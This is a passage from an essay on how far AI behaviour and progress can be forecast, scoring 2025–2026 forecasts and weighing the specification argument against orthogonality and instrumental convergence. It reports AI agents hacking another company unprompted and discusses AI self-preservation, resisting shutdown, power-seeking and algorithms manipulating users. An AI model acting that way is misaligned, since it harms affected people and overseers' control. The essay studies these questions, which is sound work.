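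Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how odd this kind of knowledge is. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent gives every legal move a probability. With 20 legal moves and no idea at all, the opponent can give each one 5%. RandomBlue chooses its moves by lottery, using exactly those probabilities. So at each turn the opponent has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But the opponent should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. What the opponent knows about Deep Blue's aim appears nowhere in the move-by-move probabilities. (Someone with unlimited time could work out the result by following every possible line of play to its end. Real people cannot, which is why the two kinds of belief come apart.)

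A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. Deep Blue estimates a value V for each move and plays the highest. Suppose the opponent expected move x and Deep Blue plays z. Then Deep Blue must have found that

V(z) > V(x)

and the likeliest explanation is that z is better than anything the opponent had noticed. The opponent should become more pessimistic. When RandomBlue plays a move that the opponent thought unlikely, the lottery has probably just landed on a bad one, and the opponent can cheer up.

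One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader had a good answer. Someone who knows the odds of the ball going left or right at each bumper can work out that it will reach the bottom, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to. And if someone raised the hole slightly, the ball would not find a way round, unlike the driver, who takes another road when one is closed.

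Another objection came from a reader who found the examples unremarkable. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a fair point, and it makes Yudkowsky's idea more useful, because it shows that his kind of forecast needs no theory of intelligence. The forecast works for anything that keeps adjusting its actions until it gets a particular result, even if the forecaster has no idea how it does so.

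### What a forecast of the outcome needs

To predict that the car will reach the airport, the passenger has to know that the driver wants to go there, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. Without knowing the driver's goal, the passenger cannot predict where the car will go. For example, a spectator who sees a strong chess player face his small daughter, and doesn't know that he has decided to let her win, will bet on him and lose. A weaker player might win by accident, so the father's skill makes the spectator more likely to be wrong.

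Samuel's checkers program has the same property, since changing one sign would have turned all its skill towards losing its pieces. Greater ability therefore makes outcomes easier to predict if the forecaster knows the system's goal, and forecasts based on the wrong goal less accurate. The outcome depends on the goal the system learned, but its makers know for certain only the goal they specified. Finding out how well the two match requires evidence about trained systems.

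Vinge and Bostrom therefore disagree less than they seemed to. If the makers of a superhuman system knew its goal, they could forecast much about the world it would bring about without foreseeing any of its methods. If they did not know its goal, they would be in roughly the position Vinge described.

Even if we know a system's goal, we can forecast only the outcomes that goal covers. A passenger being driven to the airport can count on getting there, but he may get carsick on the way unless the driver cares about that too. In Wiener's bottle factory, anyone who knew the aim could have predicted that the factory would make a great many bottles, but not that its owner would go bankrupt, because that depended on the market for bottles.

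An observer can forecast some things about a system without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move power, whatever the power was for. Many different goals require energy, materials and sturdy parts, which is known as instrumental convergence. So an observer can sometimes be surer of a capable system's intermediate steps than of its final aim, the reverse of Yudkowsky's car example.

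The world outside the chessboard also sets limits on what any mind can bring about. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, argues that intelligence is for predicting and planning, and that chaos keeps even a vastly superior mind from predicting far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by roughly the same factor at each step. If a forecaster's measurement is off by ε and the forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast stays useful for about

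T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

steps, where λ measures how fast errors grow. The logarithm makes extra precision a poor bargain. The paper's example is a rule that squares a number, subtracts 1.9 and repeats. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely extends the useful forecast only from 49 steps to 74. Weather researchers have similarly concluded that no amount of extra data will push local forecasts beyond 15 or 16 days.

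The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only modestly better than people at controlling the future. That seems too strong. Chaos is a serious obstacle to plans that must be fixed in advance, but much less of one to plans that can be corrected along the way. A driver does not need to know the state of every traffic light an hour ahead, because he can look at each one when he reaches it. A small advantage may also be enough to win a contest. By the paper's estimate, a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games. Still, a forecast that a capable system will achieve its goals deserves less confidence in an open world than in chess, and the least where the system gets only one try.

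### Forecasts for 2025

None of this helps us forecast when and how fast abilities will grow, or which ones will appear. Even if we know what a future system will aim at, we can't infer from that when it will be built. Growth models of the explosion are not much help with dates either, because a small change in the exponent moves the predicted date by years. But people have been forecasting AI progress long enough that others can check their past forecasts against what happened.

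Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest surveyed people on where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped review the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

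| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
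| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a respectable result for people who expected the world to change beyond recognition within a few years. Their forecasts were close on two of the five tests, somewhat too low on computer use, somewhat too high on software repair, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. Many had reasoned that companies would keep quiet about high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

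The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because it fell between the forecasts of two groups that both missed. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasters who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, while those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high because they read too much into the jump.

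The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The true one was nearer $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who tripled the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 58% of the ranges for revenue and 87% of those for software repair. These forecasters expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

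They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. A single event cannot show that the 30% estimate was wrong, but Epoch AI traced it to a mistake many forecasters made, which was wrongly expecting that AI could not give beginners any real help in creating such threats.

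### Eighteen months of underestimates

AI progress then went faster than almost anyone had forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it a little, and Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

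In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

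The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. AI did it in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he assumed that answering hard questions with known answers was a long way from having new ideas.

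Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, tried to forecast which abilities would appear. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. When she scored the forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), mathematics was well ahead of what she had predicted. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also found proofs good enough for a top journal, one of her 20% tasks, though it was less clear whether it could write the paper unaided. But she could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which she had thought 80% likely, and a wedding for 100 was clearly out of reach. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones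 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

Her list shows that how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to which abilities come next. Almost anyone who can do research mathematics can easily order a cake. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) notes a better guide, which is how quickly and easily a system can find out whether it is succeeding. A proof checker gives a result at once, while caterers take days to reply and guests change their minds.

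One well-known forecast erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and setting off an explosion within a few years. The AI Futures Project later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By 2026 the pace was 70 to 90%, according to Todd. Progress that the scenario expected in a year would take about 18 months at 65% of its pace, and a little over 13 months at 90%. Yet the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

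Forecasters have also predicted when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that they rebuilt their model with better evidence and that their dates became only slightly earlier. Such a small change after a year of startling news is some evidence that the news was within what they expected.

Longer-run forecasts differ much more, and nobody can score them yet. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel that, according to its introduction to the panel, started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform all but the very best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens this century, the median expert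 expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The AI Digest's forecasters considered a harder milestone, since theirs appears to include physical work, but half of them expected it by 2030.

Slow forecasts have done badly lately, but this doesn't show that the early dates are right. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines by 2030 were no better at predicting 2025 test scores than people who expected them later. They did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can also predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about what they lead to.

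### Errors that forecasters can correct

Underestimating a trend is different from being unable to forecast it. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos light are still useful to anyone who knows about the error. If AI progress were impossible to forecast, we would expect misses in every direction and no group to do better than another. The record is more regular: most people predicted slower progress than occurred, company leaders and AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress, and experts beat superforecasters.

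Many of the misses also share one cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so those forecasts were all too low. He also realised that on many tests a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

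Forecasters have been much worse at anticipating changes in the trend. The announcement of o3 revealed more than a year's worth of expected progress at once. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as needing another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin could find no breakthrough to explain the change. The models had become reliable enough, step by step, to be worth using unsupervised. Such cases make it look reasonable to guess, as Vinge did, that researchers might set off an intelligence explosion while adjusting some parameters, though neither case was an explosion.

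Extending the current trend is not always safe either. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. Growth will obviously slow before then, but a forecaster can't tell when from the trend alone. Progress is also becoming harder to measure. By July 2026 the best systems had reached the top of METR's scale of task lengths, and METR had not managed to produce standard tasks long enough for them to fail.

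All these forecasts cover a period in which people still did much of the research, so we cannot tell from them how well anyone would forecast during a full intelligence explosion. Progress could outrun forecasting without becoming unknowable, because the same forecasting skill would cover less time. Suppose forecasts are useful up to about a year ahead at today's pace. Chan and colleagues describe an acceleration in which a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. With the same skill, forecasters would then see about five weeks ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls its panel once a month, would have time for one round, and a legislature could do very little.

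AI may be able to do some of the forecasting itself. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the spring of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a similar result from another contest compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. That objection does not apply to Wilson's contest, where people and AI systems competed in the same season.

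A person cannot foresee every move of a much stronger chess player, but might foresee many of them with the help of a computer about as strong as that player. It is uncertain whether AI forecasters could give similar help with an intelligence explosion. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that they now match the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but says researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of question. One of his examples is conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chances of another. Whether slowing down an explosion would make it safer is a question of this kind.

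## The argument that AI learns only what it is told to aim at

Being unable to foresee AI's progress would matter less if everything an AI system learned had to serve aims people had chosen. This is the hope behind the specification argument, whose oldest source is Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

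Lovelace warned her readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. It could not originate anything, she wrote, but it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the same note she worked out how it would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Twenty-five cards, each ordering one operation, would be enough to calculate as many of the numbers as anyone liked. People would write every order without needing to know the answers. Lovelace thought the machine might be most valuable for calculations too long for anyone to attempt by hand.

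A century later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) treated her remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He thought people who found this unconvincing were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is false, since someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still not know the best opening move.

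The surprises Turing describes are a good reply to anyone who thinks that whoever writes a machine's instructions can foresee its behaviour, but they don't show that the machine has aims of its own. By his account, many of them came from his own mistakes, and the machine was doing what he had set it to do.

Turing came closer to the modern argument when he described machines that learn. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", and the teacher may have very little idea of what happens inside the machine. Turing thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and he noted in a footnote that Lovelace had not used the word "only". Without that word, her remark is about what people can get a machine to do, whereas the specification argument depends on the stronger claim that a machine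 can do nothing beyond that.

### Domingos and the goals people program

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018) that a learning machine is free to decide only how to reach the goals people give it. People can give it a goal, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport, without programming it in detail. According to Domingos, its goals stay the same as it gets better at the task, and it automatically discards solutions that bring it no closer to them. He added that people can check that the results are what they wanted and that the machine has kept to any constraints, such as the rules of the road.

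One of his examples comes from a laboratory at Columbia University, where primitive robots try to crawl or fly. The laboratory periodically mixes and mutates the best-performing designs and 3-D prints a new generation from them. The first robots can barely move, but after thousands or tens of thousands of generations, the process has produced robot spiders and dragonflies. People choose the task that every design has to do well at, though they don't have to think of the forms themselves.

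Domingos had put the point more strongly in his 2015 book, *The Master Algorithm*. According to The Daily Beast's review, *The Search for the God Algorithm*, he wrote that even an infinitely powerful computer would be "only an extension of our will and nothing to fear". The reviewer still worried that a machine as complex as a human mind might become conscious. But consciousness seems irrelevant, since even Samuel's checkers program could have ended up with the wrong goal. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found much of the book misleading in his SIAM News review, *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), but agreed with Domingos that there was no danger of computers developing their own goals and turning on people.

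Domingos did see one danger in the goals that people supply. He wrote that AI systems are liable to take instructions too literally, so people should think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time at all costs. The features of learning machines that reassured Domingos would make such a car dangerous. It would keep its goal unchanged throughout the journey and discard every solution that made its passenger late, including any that involved stopping at red lights.

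### LeCun's planning machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, wants to build the link between machines and human aims into the machines themselves. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes a system that plans in four stages:

1. It estimates the present state of the world from what it perceives.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions and uses a world model, a learned simulator, to predict the state that would follow each one.
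3. It gives the sequence a cost. A task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives measure how unsafe each state along the way would be.
4. It searches for the sequence with the lowest cost.

In the simplest version, the system chooses its actions to minimise

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. People set both, and LeCun calls the guardrails "immutable".

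Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of hot soup to a table five metres away, and a child is sitting on the floor in between. T is the number of metres by which the soup falls short of the table, G is a penalty for the risk of scalding someone, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest T + G. Walking straight past the child gets the soup to the table, but the total is 50 because of the risk. Staying put gives a total of 5, because the soup has not moved. Going the long way round gives a total of 1, for a slight risk of spilling, so the robot takes that route. If furniture blocked that route, the robot would stay where it was.

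The robot's safety depends on its predictions and its penalties. If the world model fails to predict that the child might stand up, the robot will calculate no risk in walking straight past and will do it. LeCun proposes having the system consider a range of plausible futures and plan for the average or the worst of them, which helps if the range includes the one that happens. The size of the penalty also matters, because an immutable guardrail can still be outweighed. If the makers had set the penalty at 3 instead of 50 and the long way round were blocked, the robot would walk past the child, since 3 is less than 5.

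For longer tasks, LeCun's design plans at several levels. His example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level determines that he must first get to the airport. This becomes the goal of the level below, which determines that he needs a taxi, and to get one he must go down to the street. A person supplies only the destination, and the machine sets all the other goals, which Samuel would have called subsidiary intentions.

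LeCun does not think that today's language models work like this. In 2024 he described them as uncontrollable, because they produce one word after another without planning. In a Paris talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design, whereas language models are made safe by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. His position is more modest than Domingos's, because he holds that learning alone does not guarantee that a machine will serve human aims and that engineers have to build it to do so.

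LeCun is nevertheless relaxed about existing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone directing them to. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain the agents.

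### The argument in steps

Neither Domingos nor LeCun sets the whole argument out, but one can assemble it from what they and Turing wrote:

1. A machine can learn only if it has a criterion of success, some way of telling better attempts from worse ones.
2. People supply the criterion.
3. The criterion does not change while the machine learns.
4. Learning discards whatever does badly by the criterion.
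5. Whatever the machine gains therefore stays within human aims, and its progress cannot run away from people.

The first four steps are a fair description of most machine learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a machine solving problems needs one part to search for answers and another to check whether an answer is good. Where a computer cannot do the checking, a person has to say which answers were good. The criterion sometimes changes between stages of training, but developers are the ones who change it.

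The conclusion is harder to assess because it combines three claims. The first is that an AI pursues only the goals it is given. The second is that it gains only the abilities it is trained to have. The third concerns pace, and holds that an AI needs further training for each new ability. One of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI limited to the abilities it was trained to have may still use them for goals nobody gave it, and an AI that pursues only its assigned goals may quickly teach itself many new abilities.

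The same is true of AI. A system might have no aims except those people gave it, or gain only the abilities that its training signal rewards, or need a new human specification for each advance. The first four steps are not enough to establish any of these claims.

### Goals

The claim that AI learns only what it is told to aim at relies mostly on people supplying the training criterion and on that criterion staying fixed. But the criterion is the goal people specify, and the claim is about the goal the machine learns. The argument therefore also has to assume that a machine trained by a criterion ends up aiming at it.

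In LeCun's design the claim is nearly true by construction, because the system evaluates the cost functions people gave it every time it makes a plan. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because discarding low scores cannot distinguish between two goals that score equally well. The girl who earned coins for finishing books, for example, cared only for detective stories.

Even if a machine aims at what people specified, they may have wanted something else. The phrase "within human aims" can refer to what people specified or to what they wanted, and the argument is reassuring only if the two are the same. Domingos's car stays within the aim its passenger typed in. If LeCun is right about OpenAI's agents, they also stayed within their instructions while breaking into another company's systems.

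The claim also has to be limited to final goals, because a machine that makes plans will set itself intermediate goals that nobody gave it, such as getting to the airport. People may not like those intermediate goals, even if the final goal is fixed. Domingos could reply that people get to check the results. That safeguard is sensible, but it has nothing to do with how machines learn. It depends on people being able to judge the results before any damage is done, which Wiener doubted.

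### Abilities

An argument in Turing's paper seems to support the claim about abilities. If a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each reward or punishment at best halves the remaining possibilities, so n of them can single out one possibility from at most 2ⁿ. Twenty can single out one from about a million, which is too few to identify a string of five random letters, because there are nearly 12 million such strings. Turing gave the example of a child who had to learn a poem this way and would suffer many blows, one for every wrong guess.

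He concluded that teachers would need other channels, such as a language for giving orders, and that with them a machine could learn with far fewer rewards. A language model likewise learns from text before anyone rewards its answers, so the number of rewards is a poor measure of how much it can learn.

Much also depends on what it means to reward an ability. If it means that somebody chose the ability and scored it, the claim is strong, but the first four steps do not imply it. They allow a machine to gain any ability that helps it score well, whether or not anyone thought of it. If "reward" covers everything that helps, the claim is almost true by definition, and it hardly limits what a machine can learn when the criterion is as broad as predicting what people will write next. Abilities that make no difference to the score can also survive as by-products, because a process that removes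 what lowers the score may leave them in place.

James Manyika, a Google executive, told LeCun in their conversation that scientists often explore out of curiosity, without knowing what they are looking for, so it was unclear what objective a machine doing the same would have. LeCun replied that a machine could estimate how reliable its own predictions were, try the actions whose results it was least sure of, and correct its model when it turned out to be wrong. He compared this to babies of about eight months who keep throwing their toys off a highchair to watch them fall. People would still have set the machine's goal, which is to predict better. But that goal doesn't specify any particular ability, and what the machine learned would depend largely on what it found.

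An ability can also be used for purposes other than the one it was learned for. An apprentice who learned to open locks to help people who had lost their keys can open the same locks for any other reason. Even if we had a complete list of what an AI system had been rewarded for, we would not know what it might do with the abilities it gained.

### Pace

Turing compared putting an idea into a machine to sending a neutron into an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance dies away. In a large enough one, it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing on average less than one idea for each one they receive, but that a few could turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" too. Turing admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, but it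 illustrates the claim about pace, which is that AI research, like the small pile, dies down unless people keep putting something in.

The first four steps give no reason to believe this, and the fixed criterion suggests the opposite. If one criterion can guide a long series of improvements, people do not have to supply a new one each time. The Columbia robots went through thousands of generations on the instruction to crawl or fly. An instruction to build AI systems that are better at AI research might keep working for just as long. AI could then make years of progress in a few weeks while pursuing exactly the goal people had set. The growth equation for an intelligence explosion has no term for who chose the goal, so the explosion argument and the claim about goals could both be true.

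The claim about pace also requires that criteria stop being useful and that only people can replace them. The first premise is plausible, because a system that gets full marks on a test has nothing more to learn from it, and someone or something has to write a harder one. Whether that must be a person depends on what AI systems can do, which can't be worked out from the logic of learning.

LeCun expects people to stay in charge. Even if AI systems become better than scientists at research, he told Manyika, "we will still be their boss" and will tell them what to work on. But he compares this to a PhD supervisor who suggests an area and asks the student to come back with something interesting. One such instruction can cover months of work. When Manyika asked whether human direction would limit what science could achieve, LeCun said it would do so no more than a supervisor limits a student.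 Direction this loose seems unlikely to slow progress much.

LeCun has other reasons for doubting an explosion. In December 2025, he said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that training ever-larger language models would never lead to superintelligence, and he believes that AI still needs several new ideas. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued in Seoul the following October that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. He also said that present AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. That exception is important to this question because much of AI research consists of mathematics and software.

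Domingos relied on physics, rather than on AI's goals, to rule out an explosion. In response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's vision of endlessly accelerating self-improvement, he argued that the laws of physics limit how powerful any computer can be, and he thought computers were already close to those limits in some respects. Chan and colleagues also accept such limits, but a large acceleration could still happen before computers reach them.

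## What each view expects goal specification to do

Many people who fear an intelligence explosion agree with Samuel and Domingos that a machine pursues the goal people give it. Nate Soares made this point in a talk at Google when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. In MIRI's transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he dismisses the idea that an AI system could break free of its source code, because everything it does comes from running code that people wrote and started. Samuel had used almost the same argument to argue that there was nothing to fear.

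Soares's example was the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and always does whatever maximizes its expected score. It floods the workshop without ever disobeying, for two reasons. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as dry floors and nobody getting killed. And even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, adding another bucket makes it slightly surer.

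The specification argument holds that a machine stays a tool because people give it its goal, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the given goal is the problem. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and could not stop a superhuman machine that was pursuing a wrong one. In one of his examples, which does not depend on an intelligence explosion, companies had social-media algorithms maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users' preferences.

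Domingos expected people to check the results, but Bostrom and Russell doubt that people could check a superhuman system in time.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to drop a foolish goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

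Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He claimed only that these combinations are possible, not that they are equally likely. The specification argument depends on a similar thesis, because if greater intelligence gave a machine new goals, people could not count on it to keep the one they had given it.

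Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would have to outdo people at virtually everything, including thinking about what is worth doing. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop, and they see no reason why such a machine couldn't do the same. The orthogonality thesis, however, covers only skill at reaching a given goal. Programs with that skill alone already beat everyone at Go, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

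In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a machine reconsidering its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips, and will usually find that it would not. It can understand human ethics without caring about it. Häggström allows that the machine would change its goal if a stronger AI captured it and offered it a mountain of paperclips to do so, because the change would then serve its present goal.

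This reply works for a machine that judges everything by one definite goal. People do not seem to have such a goal, and Häggström thinks we change our goals partly because we are unsure what they are. A neural network trained on human writing may have equally unclear goals. If so, it might revise them as people do, which would be a problem for the specification argument too. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could motivate any mind that understood them. Bostrom answers that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever it needs to understand them.

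*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis because intelligence evolved to keep organisms alive, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals to be more common than others, but it does not make the rest impossible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that almost every combination can exist in any environment, from a weak one, that each can exist in at least some environment. Neither version predicts which goals training will produce. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers it fair to suppose that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing.

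### Steps that help with almost any goal

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a system whose final goal was to have only 32 paperclips might use spare resources to keep recounting them.

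LeCun has argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, answers that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to preserve itself even without such an instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it stops working.

Instrumental convergence also fills a gap in Good's argument, which showed only that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. If more intelligence helps with almost any goal, the machine would usually have a reason to design that better machine. It would also have a reason to give its successor the same final goal, including any mistake its makers had made in specifying that goal.

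But a step can be useful without being worth taking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe must show that systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) likewise argues that a catastrophe would set back many final goals, so a system with those goals might have good reason to let people shut it down.

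In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to support Bostrom, based on a kind of counting. Suppose a robot will end up in one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state gets a different reward at random. "Off" gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so most assignments give the robot a reason to avoid it. Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 100 dream states and the three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 97% of the time, so most assignments give the robot a reason to go there and stay. If that seems silly because the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what a robot will do.

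Gallow also tested the thesis mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires picked at random, and worked out which choices those desires would favour. He found that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires the same and give her more choices later, but has no general tendency to seek survival or resources. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not even preserve its goals.

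Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends Bostrom. He finds that power helps with most goals in a precise sense, but that without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which option gives it more power. For example, a boat is more useful than a horse to someone who wants to cross a sea. Bostrom's thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

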